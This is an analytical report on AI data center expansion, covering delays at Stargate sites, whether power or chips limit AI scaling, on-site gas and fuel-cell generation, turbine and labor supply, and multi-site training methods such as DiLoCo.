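At Abilene, the power was ready before the buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) tracks the site through satellite images and company statements. The on-site power plant looked complete in March and the main substation in July, when workers were still fitting out four of the eight buildings. Oracle had delivered six buildings by September 10, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started operating around November 1. In November 2025 Epoch AI had forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July, so the site was about four months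 behind that forecast. Labor, equipment or late chips could explain the delay, but a lack of electricity probably can't.

Two other sites in the same forecast appear even further behind schedule. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, Georgia, to reach roughly 1 GW in March and Meta's Prometheus site to pass 1 GW in May. In late November it estimated their IT power at 636 MW and 676 MW, or about 760 MW and 810 MW of facility power at its usual ratio for such companies. Some of this apparent delay may be measurement error, because Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

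### Waiting for permission

Oracle's Wisconsin site has buildings but no way to power them without a new high-voltage line, which American Transmission Company had planned to finish by the end of 2027. *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over* (Tomich, 2026) reports that in August the state's Public Service Commission revoked its earlier finding that the company's application was complete. The company had added or replaced 564 documents since that finding, according to Wallstreetcn. It applied again on September 18, which restarted the legal time limit for the review.

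The research firm Aterio estimated three possible dates for full power: August 2028, October 2028 (its base case) and April 2029. But the commission has taken nearly a year to review similar lines, and Aterio notes that this record fits the April date best. *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 310 MW could arrive earlier, in late 2027.

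Even before the review restarted, Epoch AI didn't expect the whole campus to be finished before the last quarter of 2028. If full power arrives that October, the delay will mostly affect the buildings that are ready first and have little effect on the last ones.

Money could not have prevented this delay, because Oracle can't pay the commission to decide faster. Goldman Sachs's figures imply that each month without the site defers $850 million to $900 million of revenue. Three months of that revenue would roughly cover the transmission project, which is now expected to cost $2.5 billion to $2.7 billion. Oracle has already agreed to pay about $1.1 billion for equipment to stabilize the grid.

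Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico lacks permission for its fuel supply. The site will make its own electricity in fuel cells, which need natural gas. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state twice refused the route of a 17-mile gas pipeline, and that the pipeline's completion date slipped from August 2026 to February 2027. Oracle then sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside its control may excuse it from a contract. Oracle wants relief from rent if the planned 2028 opening is late, but says it isn't leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

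Oracle is considering trucking in gas, as it already does near Salt Lake City, at about four times the cost of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). At the prices used earlier, quadrupling a site's entire power bill would add $2.1 billion per gigawatt a year, or 9 to 11 weeks of rent. The actual increase should be smaller because fuel is only part of the bill. Oracle clearly places a high value on additional power, although trucking in enough gas for the whole campus may not be practical.

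The pipeline delay will not necessarily make the data center late. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), last updated a week before Oracle's notice became public, still projected full computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2028.

The Texas site in Shackelford County had a similar problem until recently. Its first permit allowed 709 MW of gas engines, less than half what the campus needs, and Texas then stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months. On November 19 the power supplier received a permit for 2,582 MW, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). The timing mattered because Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor on January 19, campaigned on pausing all data center permits but says she cannot stop projects that already have them.

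These three sites account for about 5.5 GW of Stargate's planned 9.6 GW. In each case the developer had found a source of energy but needed state approval for the line, pipeline or engines. CSIS and Anthropic both warned about this kind of delay. Epoch AI's argument that developers can pay for speed is weaker here, though Oracle's trucks show that developers can sometimes get around a missing permit by spending more.

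Permits have held up other companies too. The Week reports that Google stopped work on two data centers in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review, and that permitting delays have left a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. Labor shortages are harder to trace to particular sites because they slow many projects a little. According to 李, CSIS estimates that the existing workforce can install only about 10 to 20 GW of gas plants a year and that the industry will need more than 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030.

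Financing problems have mostly been a consequence of delay. The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record the day after news of the New Mexico notice. The closest thing to a canceled project is OpenAI's decision not to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. OpenAI said it would put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighboring 900 MW site, so even if OpenAI was short of money, the industry as a whole wasn't.

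### Projects not begun and equipment not running

Half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October, according to the market intelligence firm Currence, which Bryant cites. Goldman Sachs thinks only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. These figures suggest that announcements are a poor guide to what will open, but they give little evidence of why projects are delayed. A project that hasn't begun may lack a permit or a loan, or its developer may never have had a tenant. Such a project also has no chips waiting for it, so it doesn't add to the stock of idle hardware.

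The nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in service sounds like better evidence of idle chips. But a fast-growing industry always has a lot of money tied up in unfinished buildings. The four largest companies are spending about $730 billion in 2026. Suppose two-thirds goes on hardware, which companies usually pay for two or three months before a site opens, and one-third on buildings and power equipment, where the money waits six to twelve months on average. Then:

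- Hardware awaiting use comes to $81 billion to $122 billion.
- Buildings and power equipment come to $122 billion to $243 billion.
- Together they come to roughly $200 billion to $365 billion.

The reported total is near the top of that range. It could include some chips that have no data center to go into, particularly if the four companies hold only part of the total, but ordinary construction could account for nearly all of it.

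Morgan Stanley's analysts nevertheless wrote that there are "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them." If so, chipmakers should be seeing canceled or postponed orders. Asa Fitch of The Wall Street Journal found it curious in October that chipmakers weren't yet warning of a problem, as The Week notes. Amazon buys servers only a few months before it needs them, so it has no orders to postpone yet for a site due in 2028, which may explain part of the chipmakers' silence.

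### Chips against powered sites

Chip companies don't report their shipments in gigawatts, so any comparison with powered sites relies partly on estimates. AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW of facility power. The total computing speed of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that computing speed per watt improves by roughly 40% a year across chip generations. Dividing 2.5 by 1.4 shows that the power needed grows about 1.8-fold a year, which is the low case below. The high case assumes that it doubles every year.

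| Year | Chips shipped worldwide if trends hold | AI capacity opened worldwide | Source for capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 to 30 GW | 20 to 30 GW | Patel |
| 2027 | 42 to 60 GW | 35 to 43 GW | Tang (low), SemiAnalysis (high) |
| 2028 | 75 to 120 GW | About 40 GW | SemiAnalysis |
| Total | 141 to 210 GW | 95 to 113 GW | |

The two columns match in 2026, but a gap appears in 2027 and becomes very large in 2028. Small gaps are not meaningful because the sources mix facility power and IT power, which can differ by 30%.

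Morgan Stanley's forecast fits this pattern. The bank recently cut its estimate of the US share of world computing from 60% to 55%. At 55%, its forecast that the US will need 94 GW implies a worldwide need of about 171 GW, in the middle of the range for chips. Its forecast of 62 GW of US supply implies 113 GW worldwide, the top of the range for capacity. So the forecasters roughly agree on how many powered sites will open. The predicted shortage comes from assuming that chip sales will keep growing at their recent pace.

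Both columns are least reliable for 2028. The sites Epoch AI has tracked took or will take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, so some sites that could open in late 2028 don't exist yet, and forecasters may be missing them. The chips don't exist yet either, and to make them Nvidia's suppliers would have to more than double their output in two years, while TSMC's new fabs are still starting up.

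Epoch AI's direct count of sites allows a rough check for 2026. The 99 data centers it tracked in late November had 20.4 GW of facility power. According to Epoch AI's *Scaling Our Global AI Data Center Research* (2026), the 86 sites it tracked in September covered 44% of the world's AI computing. If that share was about the same in November, AI data centers worldwide had around 46 GW. Chips sold by then would need 52 to 57 GW, so 6 to 11 GW of chips were not running. At the end of 2025, the figure was 6 to 12 GW.

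On this evidence, the idle stock has not grown, even though total sales nearly doubled. For the power-first view to be right, it would have to grow faster than sales. But this check could easily be wrong by several gigawatts in either direction. The 46 GW figure could be too low because the tracked sites have newer chips than average, or too high because Epoch AI's coverage has probably increased since September.

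### Which constraint binds, and where

For the largest American projects due in 2027 and 2028, the tightest limit is probably the supply of finished sites with power. The evidence includes Oracle's troubles in Wisconsin and New Mexico, Microsoft's late deliveries from other builders, and the shortfall in powered buildings that Tang described for 2027. Developers are waiting for permission to connect generators, and in some places for people to finish the buildings. The country has enough fuel, and there is no obvious shortage of generators. The known delays range from about four months at Abilene to perhaps sixteen for the Wisconsin transmission line. That is somewhat worse than Epoch AI's "months" suggests, but far from a halt.

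Worldwide, the evidence for 2026 doesn't show that power limits AI scaling more than chips do. TSMC and ASML can't meet their orders and memory prices have soared, as expected in a chip shortage. But there is no good evidence that data halls with power are going unused for lack of chips. Most likely, different companies face different limits. Google has been short of its own chips, while Oracle and Anthropic have been short of working data centers. China as a whole is short of chips. Money limits weaker developers such as CoreWeave, but no large project described here failed for lack of funds after securing both chips and power.

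If chip output keeps growing on trend, powered sites should become the clearer limit in 2027, first in the United States. Three sets of figures would settle the matter:

- **Chips delivered but not running, counted every quarter with the reason.** At the end of 2025 this was 20–40% of all AI chips sold. A share well above 40%, mostly waiting for electricity, would confirm the power-first view.
- **The dates on which each site gets its full power and its servers.** If servers usually come last, chips are the problem. At Abilene the power came before the finished buildings, but Oracle hasn't published when all the chips arrived.
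- **The rent for powered halls without chips, and the resale price of new chips without a hall.** Together they would separate the two shortages in a way that the rent for a working chip can't.

Nvidia probably has most of this information already, since it tracks sites as well as chips.

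## Whether developers can generate enough power themselves

Oracle's sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico are waiting for a transmission line and a gas pipeline. A developer with its own generators can do without the transmission line but usually still needs the gas. On-site, or "behind the meter," generation means making electricity at or beside the data center and using it there without sending it through the public grid. It will probably add about 25 GW for American data centers by the end of 2028 and perhaps 40 GW by 2030, though anything from 25 to 55 GW is plausible. That should be enough for the 100 GW of AI that Epoch AI projects for 2030, but not for the fastest forecasts.

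### Five kinds of generator

A large combined-cycle plant gets its high efficiency by burning gas in one turbine and using the hot exhaust to make steam for a second. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines that arrive almost fully assembled. Gas engines have pistons, like a truck's. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Solar panels need batteries for the night and gas generators for long cloudy spells to run a data center around the clock.

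The turbine wait times below come from Epoch AI, and most of the other figures come from an October 2026 Morgan Stanley note, as reported in 财联社's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW* (2026). The cost for large plants comes from Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*, and the $125 figure for engines comes from Modo Energy.

| Generator | Order to operation | Cost per MWh | Supply |
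|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbines | 3 to 4 years in 2025, longer now | Over $100 | 60 to 70 GW a year worldwide, for all gas turbines |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 18 to 24 months | At most $132 | 61 ordered from GE Vernova in one quarter |
| Gas engines | Roughly 18 months, inferred below | $125 | Two big makers booked to 2028 |
| Fuel cells | Under 6 months | $131 | About 2 GW a year from Bloom Energy |
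| Solar, batteries and gas backup | About 2 years, according to its proponents | Depends on how much gas it burns | US factories can make 55 GW of panels a year |

Power from the grid costs only $89 per megawatt-hour in Morgan Stanley's model, but a new connection can take five to seven years. The bank therefore adds a charge of $4,500 per kilowatt for each year that chips sit idle waiting for power. A plant that runs at 80% of capacity for 15 years produces about 105,000 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt, so each year of delay adds about $42 per megawatt-hour. With this charge, grid power costs $323 and engines cost $189, while fuel cells stay at $131. If Modo Energy's estimate of $125 for engines is comparable, the bank is assuming that engines take about a year and a half to arrive.

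The charge makes sense only for a developer that has already bought its chips. For that developer it may be too low, because a gigawatt of AI computing rents for at least twice the $4.5 billion a year that Morgan Stanley assumes. Fuel cells do so well mainly because they are available quickly. When the bank modeled a 2030 market in which every kind of generator was readily available, engines came first and fuel cells second.

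A data center without a grid connection needs its own backup for breakdowns, and how much it needs depends partly on the size of its turbines. A 1 GW site running on two 500 MW turbines would need a third to survive the loss of one, which would add 50% to its generating capacity. JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers* describes 28.3 MW turbines that Baker Hughes is supplying to data center projects in Georgia and Texas. The same site could run on 36 of these, and one spare would add less than 3%, though a real site would want several. Morgan Stanley assumes a 20% reserve overall.

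### xAI in Memphis

The best-known case of on-site generation is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. xAI took over an idle appliance factory, which Patel thinks it chose partly for the nearby gas line and water supply. It rented generators and also installed gas turbines before it had permits for them. The 140 MW data center opened in 122 days, about a seventh of the average wait for a large transformer. According to Epoch AI, xAI also took apart a gas plant overseas and imported it.

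xAI's turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky reports that in 2025 University of Tennessee researchers, working for TIME, found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, had spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed them. Gas turbines emit this pollutant, though the timing doesn't prove that they caused the whole increase.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, went on to build a power plant across the state line in Mississippi. According to a headline in ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), SpaceXAI faces a possible $6.1 million fine over data center construction in that state and new litigation over gas turbines. A gigawatt of AI computing earns that much rent in about five hours, so fines of this size are unlikely to deter anyone. A court order to switch off the turbines would cost far more. Patel suspects that Elon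 Musk would have picked Texas if he could choose again, because of the regulatory trouble in Memphis.

Oracle's New Mexico site is to run on fuel cells, the fastest generators in the table, but they need gas and the pipeline is late. xAI already had gas at its site and could install turbines before its permits arrived, whereas a pipeline company can hardly start building across other people's land before it has permits. The New Mexico campus is also about 16 times the size of xAI's first 140 MW, which makes trucked-in fuel and rented generators much less practical.

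### Who gets the turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy make about 85% of the world's gas turbines. GE Vernova planned to produce 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens planned to raise output from 22 GW to over 30 GW by 2028. Mitsubishi said it would double its output over two years but didn't say from what level. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that all manufacturers together can make 60 to 70 GW a year.

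Customers have already ordered or reserved much of this output. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported that GE Vernova had 116 GW of orders and reservations at the end of June 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031. The company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, more than five years of output at its planned 2028 rate. A developer that wants a large GE Vernova turbine before 2031 will mostly have to take over another customer's place, though some customers may give up their reservations.

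Higher turbine prices haven't deterred buyers. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. But turbines make up perhaps 20–30% of the cost of a gas plant, which Wood Mackenzie puts at $2,700 per kilowatt. A rise of that size therefore adds no more than about $400 per kilowatt, compared with about $44,000 per kilowatt for the data center itself.

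The American share of orders has probably grown. S&P Global (2026) reports that data center demand in the contiguous United States pushed turbine orders to 51 GW in 2025, and *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) reports that worldwide orders passed 100 GW. If the 51 GW are all American, the United States placed about half of the world's orders, more than the 20–40% of their revenue that the three big manufacturers recently earned there.

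AI's share is harder to pin down. Data center operators are only 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers, but utilities and power companies also buy turbines to supply data centers. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counts 378 GW of gas plants in development in the United States, of which 189 GW would directly power data centers. From there:

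- At 60 to 70 GW a year, manufacturers will deliver 240 to 280 GW from 2026 to 2029. (Few large turbines delivered in 2030 will be running by the end of that year.)
- If the United States gets 30–50%, that is 72 to 140 GW.
- If half of those go to data centers, they get 36 to 70 GW.
- Counting 80% as reliable at peak demand, as Epoch AI does, leaves 29 to 56 GW by 2030.

The same calculation for 2028 includes only turbines delivered in 2026 and 2027. Customers ordered most of those before the American surge, so a US share of 20–40% is more realistic, which would give data centers 10 to 22 GW. Morgan Stanley's base case of 19 GW from turbines and engines over 2026 to 2028 is within that range. Bloom Energy's fuel cells bring the bank's total to 25 GW.

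Developers who can't get large turbines are buying other machines. Planned engine capacity for American data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW, according to Martos. Patel mentions ship engines at a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. New turbine suppliers are also winning more orders. According to another ServerNews headline, South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in American turbine orders. But engine buyers now face a wait too, as Morgan Stanley reports that the manufacturers INNIO and Caterpillar are booked to 2028.

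Most of the proposed plants will never open. Michael Thomas, founder of the market intelligence firm Cleanview, told Axios (*A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*, 2026) that about 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically reached operation. He expects only 20–25% this time, because many depend on uncertain data centers. More than half of the plants proposed for data centers have no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and only 16.9 GW were under construction in August. If 30% of the proposed 189 GW opened at an even pace over ten years, data centers would have about 25 GW by the end of 2030. The total should be somewhat higher, because engines and small turbines take much less time to install than the plants in Thomas's historical record.

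### Pipelines, workers and air permits

Gas plants also need workers to install them. CSIS estimates that the existing US workforce can install 10 to 20 GW of gas plants a year, a figure 李 cites secondhand. At that rate, they could finish 50 to 100 GW from 2026 to 2030. If half went to data centers, that would be 25 to 50 GW, slightly less than the turbine supply would allow. The 52 GW already under construction in the United States would take the same workforce about two and a half to five years.

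This limit can ease, but only slowly. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* puts the need for additional skilled workers at 140,000 in its high case and projects the worst shortages in regions with several large projects. EnergyNow (2026) cites a projection that 41% of construction workers will retire by 2031. Companies that build gas plants were already booking projects through 2031 when Wood Mackenzie examined the market.

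Developers who build their own power plants need the same electricians who are building the data centers. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that about 5,000 people were working on the 1.2 GW Abilene site, which implies some 400,000 workers to build 100 GW at the same time. Dylan Patel agreed that labor was a "humongous constraint." He expects electricians' wages to double or triple, foreign workers to come to the United States, and Asian factories to ship whole rows of servers with the power and cooling already connected. Engines and fuel cells also require less on-site labor than combined-cycle plants, because factory workers do more of the assembly.

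Pipelines add cost and delay. Construction Owners' *Gas power push returns but risks remain high* puts the cost of a new gas plant at $4,000 to $4,500 per kilowatt, including infrastructure and fuel commitments, compared with Wood Mackenzie's estimate of $2,700. Even the higher estimate is only about a tenth of the cost of the data center, so developers can afford it. They have less control over the pipeline's route. The head of a pipeline trade group said interest in building was the highest since about 2010, which suggests that pipeline companies will try to meet the demand, but each new line needs permission.

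Patel thinks the Trump administration has made air permits much easier to get and that a developer in the middle of Texas can avoid much of the red tape. Developers seem to agree about Texas, where they have proposed 77 GW of gas plants for data centers. But Texas stopped approving such plants for two months in 2026, which delayed Stargate's Shackelford County site. Engines and small turbines avoid the turbine queue, but air permits for them may be harder to get because they burn more gas per unit of electricity than combined-cycle plants and emit more pollution. Fuel cells are cleaner and quieter but cost more up front.

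### Sunlight in the desert and in orbit

Solar power could avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI describes a proposal to power data centers of 100 MW to 1 GW with off-grid microgrids in the Southwest, each combining solar panels, batteries and some gas backup. According to the proposal, the region has the potential for over 1,000 GW, and a site could be operating in around two years. However, the proposal allows one to two years to acquire land and permits and another one to two years to build, for a total of two to four years.

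In December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar. The Stargate campuses under construction in late 2026 use the grid, gas turbines, gas engines or fuel cells. One obstacle to solar is assembling enough land in one place, although the United States has plenty of sunny land. A gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometers. Good American sites get the equivalent of only about five hours of full sun a day, so running a 1 GW data center on sunlight alone would take about 4.8 GW of panels, covering well over twice the area of Manhattan.

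Batteries are another obstacle. A 1 GW data center running on solar would need 14 GWh of storage to get through fourteen hours without useful sun, a quarter of the battery storage the United States installed in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects data centers to buy 169 GWh of storage in 2030. If all of it went to solar-powered sites, it would support about 12 GW of data centers.

Gas backup reduces the number of panels and batteries a solar site needs, but it also weakens the case for solar. A site that has to keep running through a cloudy week needs enough generators for nearly its full load, so the developer still has to wait for turbines or engines and arrange a gas supply. Once those are in place, the panels mainly save fuel. A developer in a hurry would probably start with gas and add solar later.

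Musk proposes putting the chips in orbit, where solar power is almost free and nobody needs a local permit. Patel doubts that this will make sense before 2030, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing and orbital data centers would need the same scarce chips. Testing the chips on the ground, taking the systems apart and launching them might take an extra six months, a tenth of a chip's five-year useful life. About 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need to be unplugged or sent back after installation, which is hard to do in space. Large models also run across many chips, so satellites would need fast laser links, which cost more than ordinary cables and fail more often than the chips. Musk's argument about permits is stronger, since they are holding up several of the largest American sites, but the extra six months would be about as long as many of those delays.

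### Whether this lifts the limit

Morgan Stanley's October note also compares supply and demand for American data centers from 2026 to 2029:

| | GW |
|---|---|
| New demand | 160 |
| Projects under construction with a grid connection | 21.8 |
| Other spare capacity on the grid | 36.2 |
| On-site generators already bought | 22.8 |
| Nuclear, weighted by its chance of opening | 2.8 |
| Still missing | 76.5 |

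The four sources of supply add up to about 83 GW, though Morgan Stanley describes a severe shortage. That is slightly more than the 80 GW that the United States still had to add after 2025 to reach Epoch AI's 100 GW, and it arrives a year earlier. On-site generators that developers have already bought could therefore close the gap if Epoch AI's projection is right, but developers need more than four times as many if Morgan Stanley's is right.

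The least certain figure is Morgan Stanley's 58 GW from the grid. SemiAnalysis expects spare capacity to run out by 2027. If the grid could supply only half of the 58 GW, on-site generation would have to provide around 50 GW by 2030, which is near the top of what turbine supply and labor seem to allow. Patel expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to be behind the meter, which would be 40 GW of an 80 GW expansion.

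Morgan Stanley thinks the world's factories could come fairly close to making enough generating equipment for even the higher demand it forecasts. It expects enough turbines, engines and fuel cells for data centers worldwide in 2027 and 2028, followed by a shortfall of 15 GW in 2029 and 29 GW in 2030, when data centers will need about 150 GW. It warns that it may be overestimating supply, because some new equipment will go to other industries and new manufacturers may not deliver. SemiAnalysis forecasts demand that would be harder to meet. It expects the United States to add 84 GW of data centers in 2030 alone. Powering half of that capacity on site would take as much new on-site generation in one year as the country is likely to add in the previous five.

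## Whether frontier training needs its power in one place

A developer that can't get several gigawatts at one site may still be able to get a few hundred megawatts at each of many sites. Smaller sites work well for inference. Users' requests are independent of one another, so a company can keep a copy of the model at every site and send each request wherever there is spare capacity. Training is harder to divide, because all the chips in a run are improving the same model and have to combine their results every few seconds.

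A local power limit therefore matters more for training but probably won't stop it. A developer that lays enough fiber between its sites should be able to train one model across thousands of kilometers with little delay. Until about 2028, the largest campuses should have room for the largest runs anyway.

### How much power one run will need

The forecast of 4 to 16 GW for the largest run of 2030, which Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) made in August 2025, also put the largest run of 2028 at 1 to 2 GW. The calculation in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) combines three growth rates:

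**growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)**

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The forecast assumes that each year computing per watt will rise by 33–52% and runs will get 10–20% longer. At the midpoint of each range, the power needed grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year.

Power used to grow more slowly, by a factor of 2.2 a year, partly because training runs were getting 25–50% longer each year, which spread the work over more time. Many runs now last about 100 days, and competition discourages much longer ones because a run of more than about 15 months would be overtaken by one that started later on better chips.

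The forecast covers only demand, and EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power. It also noted that developers might accept slower growth in computation once they can't make training runs much longer, in which case power demand would grow more slowly too.

So far, single sites have grown fast enough to power the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing speed has doubled every seven months, a difference roughly consistent with chips doing 40% more computing per watt each year. In November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site held the power record with about 1,037 MW of IT power, by Epoch AI's estimate, or roughly 1.2 GW for the whole facility. If the largest run drew 100 MW in early 2025 and has grown as forecast, it would now draw about 0.6 GW,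 half of what that site can supply.

The largest campus that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is less than the 3.6 GW the recent pace implies, but enough for a run of 1 to 2 GW. A 4 GW run in 2030 might fit on OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio, if the first phase is finished by then. A 16 GW run would be several times too large for any of these sites. Distance between sites therefore matters mainly for runs after 2028, and for developers that can't get one of the few giant campuses.

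### What the chips exchange

Each training step has four parts:

1. Several copies of the model each process their own share of a batch of data.
2. Each copy calculates how every parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) should change to reduce its errors. These results are called gradients.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy makes the same change to its parameters, and the next step begins.

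Dividing the batch among copies in this way is called data parallelism. The copies need to exchange gradients only once per step, so they can be far apart if the links between them can carry enough data.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers also have to divide each copy. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications within a layer among several chips, which must combine their partial results before the model can continue. A model with 100 layers might need around 400 of these exchanges for each piece of data. A signal in optical fiber takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so 400 exchanges between chips 1,000 km apart would add 2 seconds of delay. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism among closely connected chips, usually in the same rack.

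Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers. A group passes on its results only at the end of its block, so there are far fewer exchanges. The method suits larger models better, because doubling a model's width doubles the data each group passes on but quadruples the computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way over slow connections, compressing the data between groups by up to 100 times. But the groups depend on each other's results, so delays over long links can leave them idle.

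A company with several large data centers would most simply use data parallelism between them and all three methods inside each one.

### How much data has to travel

The usual way to average gradients is to connect the sites in a ring. They first pass partial sums around it and then pass the finished averages around. Each site has to send:

**data per step = 2 × (sites − 1) ÷ sites × parameters × bytes per parameter**

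Take a model with 10 trillion parameters and 2 bytes for each gradient:

- One full set of gradients is 20 terabytes.
- With many sites, the factor in front approaches 2, so each site sends about 40 terabytes per step.
- That is 320 terabits, which takes 3.2 seconds at 100 terabits per second.

If the chips need 5 seconds to process each batch and wait while the sites exchange data, the run takes 64% longer. Keeping the delay to 5% would require about 1,300 terabits per second of bandwidth. Using only two sites would halve both the data exchanged and the waiting time.

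Developers can avoid some of the delay by sending the gradients for the last layers while the chips are still calculating those for earlier ones. They can also use larger batches, until adding more data to each batch stops helping. Doubling the batch doubles the computing time per step but doesn't change the amount of data to exchange, so the delay falls from 64% to 32% of computing time.

### Exchanging less often

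Another approach is to let each site train alone for a while. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, every site starts with the same model and trains it on different data for up to 500 steps. The sites then average the changes to their models and use the result to update a shared model, from which each site continues training.

In the example above, the sites would exchange data once every 42 minutes instead of every 5 seconds. Even a 1-terabit-per-second link could carry the 320 terabits in just over 5 minutes. But unlike ordinary data parallelism, DiLoCo changes how the model learns. The sites' models diverge between exchanges, and averaging their changes doesn't give the same result as calculating each change together.

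Two 2025 studies gave mixed evidence on how much this matters. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) found that DiLoCo did better than ordinary training on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, while cutting communication more than 100-fold. But Epoch AI calculates from the same paper that running DiLoCo at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as cutting the training computation 1.5-fold. The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI's baseline is DiLoCo at one site, not ordinary training.

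If the efficiency loss keeps growing at that rate, getting the same result from 23 sites would take about 1.8 times as much computation as from one. A 10 GW run across those sites would achieve only as much as a 5.5 GW run at a single site, and the wasted capacity would cost far more than good fiber links.

Later versions communicate more smoothly and may lose less. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google in which sites don't have to wait for each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, and a group that breaks down can rejoin later.

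Their simulations give the bandwidth that a 5-billion-parameter model would need across eight data centers to keep its chips computing 90% of the time, if each step takes one second:

| Method | Bandwidth, gigabits per second | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 183 | The baseline |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per number | 3 | Little or none with 8 groups, slight loss with 16 |
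| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per number | 0.75 | Prediction error 0.09% higher than with 16 bits |

Compression can't go much further, because prediction error rose 32% with 2 bits and 83% with 1 bit.

The largest model in Douillard, Rush and colleagues' main comparison had 9 billion parameters. Trained with eight groups, it averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks and 55.3% on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for ordinary training. Training with more groups is harder, partly because the groups' changes to the model point in almost unrelated directions and largely cancel out when averaged. With 16 groups, the average would be about a quarter as large as a typical change. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging the size and direction of the changes separately.

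These results are much better than Epoch AI's earlier estimate would suggest, but the models are far smaller than frontier models. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest run took about 3×10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total. The method got relatively better as models and training sets grew, which is encouraging for larger runs.

Google also has a reason to use this method that is unrelated to electricity, which is that it loses less time to chip failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations at that failure rate, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the broken chips. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups did useful work 88% of the time. The simulations used a deliberately high failure rate. The advantage would also apply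 on a single campus.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Companies that can afford their own fiber may not need DiLoCo. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described a design for a 10 GW run across 23 sites, using ordinary data parallelism between them. Each site would be next to an existing gas plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. The sites would stretch from Illinois to the East Coast and south to Georgia, and 4,800 km of fiber would join them in a ring.

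Together they would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs and could do 5×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as Grok 4's run. Epoch AI tested the design on a model with 72 trillion parameters:

- The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.
- Signals would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network.
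- Each link would carry about 1,150 terabits in each direction per step. At 6,000 terabits per second, this takes 190 milliseconds.
- The whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, or less than 5% of a step.

Even if the chips did nothing during the exchanges, the run would take at most five extra days. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the network would cost only about $410 million. The data centers would cost $90 billion to build and the servers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total.

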